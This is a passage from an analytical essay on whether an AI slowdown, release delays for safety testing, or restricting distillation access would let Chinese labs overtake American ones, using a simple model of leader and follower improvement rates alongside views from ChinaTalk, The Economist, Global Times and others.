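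### Whether a slowdown would cost the leader its lead

American officials often argue that a deliberate slowdown would let China overtake the United States. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, argued that America is only six to nine months ahead and "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. The Economist, in an article in Hindustan Times, replies that Chinese labs might not overtake even a slowing leader if they depend on American models, so distillation could make AI easier to regulate.

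In the model, a leader that slows down keeps its lead as long as it still improves faster than the follower's own growth rate, $s$. If the leader halves its pace to 7.5 points a year, the gap to a follower with $s$ = 0 shrinks to 2.5 points, or four months of progress at the slower pace. With $s$ = 5, the gap settles at 1.25 points, or two months. With $s$ = 10, the follower catches up after 13 months and then pulls ahead. Whether the leader can slow down safely therefore depends on how fast a follower could improve without new teachers, which nobody has measured.

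*Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, rejects the idea that followers have no such growth. Its article *Calling China-US AI competition ‘water-skiing’ is mere self-deception* asks why American companies don't all lie down and sleep if that would stop China. This objection is weak because those companies compete with one another and would lose money by stopping. The newspaper's stronger argument is that Chinese teams publish their own research and original methods. Kevin Xu likewise forecasts in Interconnected that some followers will overtake their teachers "whether the teacher keeps teaching or not". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* agrees with Lambert that teacher outputs mainly give training a start. If that is right, $s$ is well above zero.

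ChinaTalk concludes that the United States would lose part of its lead in a slowdown, but probably not all of it. One reason is that each step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so giving some up sets a lab back less than one might expect. At the Institute for Progress's rate, American labs that gave up half of their computing power would lose about three months, a large part of a lead of six or seven months. They would lose another three with a second halving.

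A government could instead require labs to hold new models back for safety testing while they continued to train better ones. ChinaTalk argues that this would hurt followers too, because they would wait longer for new models to learn from. If following American labs saves Chinese labs six months, and the American labs delay every release by another six, the balance between the two might not change much.

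The model gives an even more favourable result for the leader because it assumes that followers learn nothing from unreleased models. With a permanent six-month delay, the gap between released American models and the followers would eventually return to 5 points, while the true gap would grow towards 12.5. But during the first six months, with no new American releases, the follower with $s$ = 10 would slightly overtake the best model on sale, and the follower with $s$ = 0 would come within about a point of it. China would appear to have caught up on public benchmarks while its labs fell further behind the models Americans were testing in private. American labs would also lose sales, though ChinaTalk doubts that all of those sales would go to Chinese companies.

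Restricting followers' access to their teachers before a slowdown could delay them or push them to develop abilities that let them overtake the leader. Suppose providers cut access by 90% for a year and the frontier then stalls, with the cut still in place. The follower with $s$ = 10 would need 11 months to catch up instead of five. The follower with $s$ = 0 would still never catch up if nothing else changed. But if the cut pushed it to build its own research until $s$ reached 10 by the time of the stall, it would catch up after 16 months and then pull ahead. The Economist suggests that American labs may regret closing off access for this reason. In the model, they would regret it only if the cut made followers more inventive than they would have become anyway.
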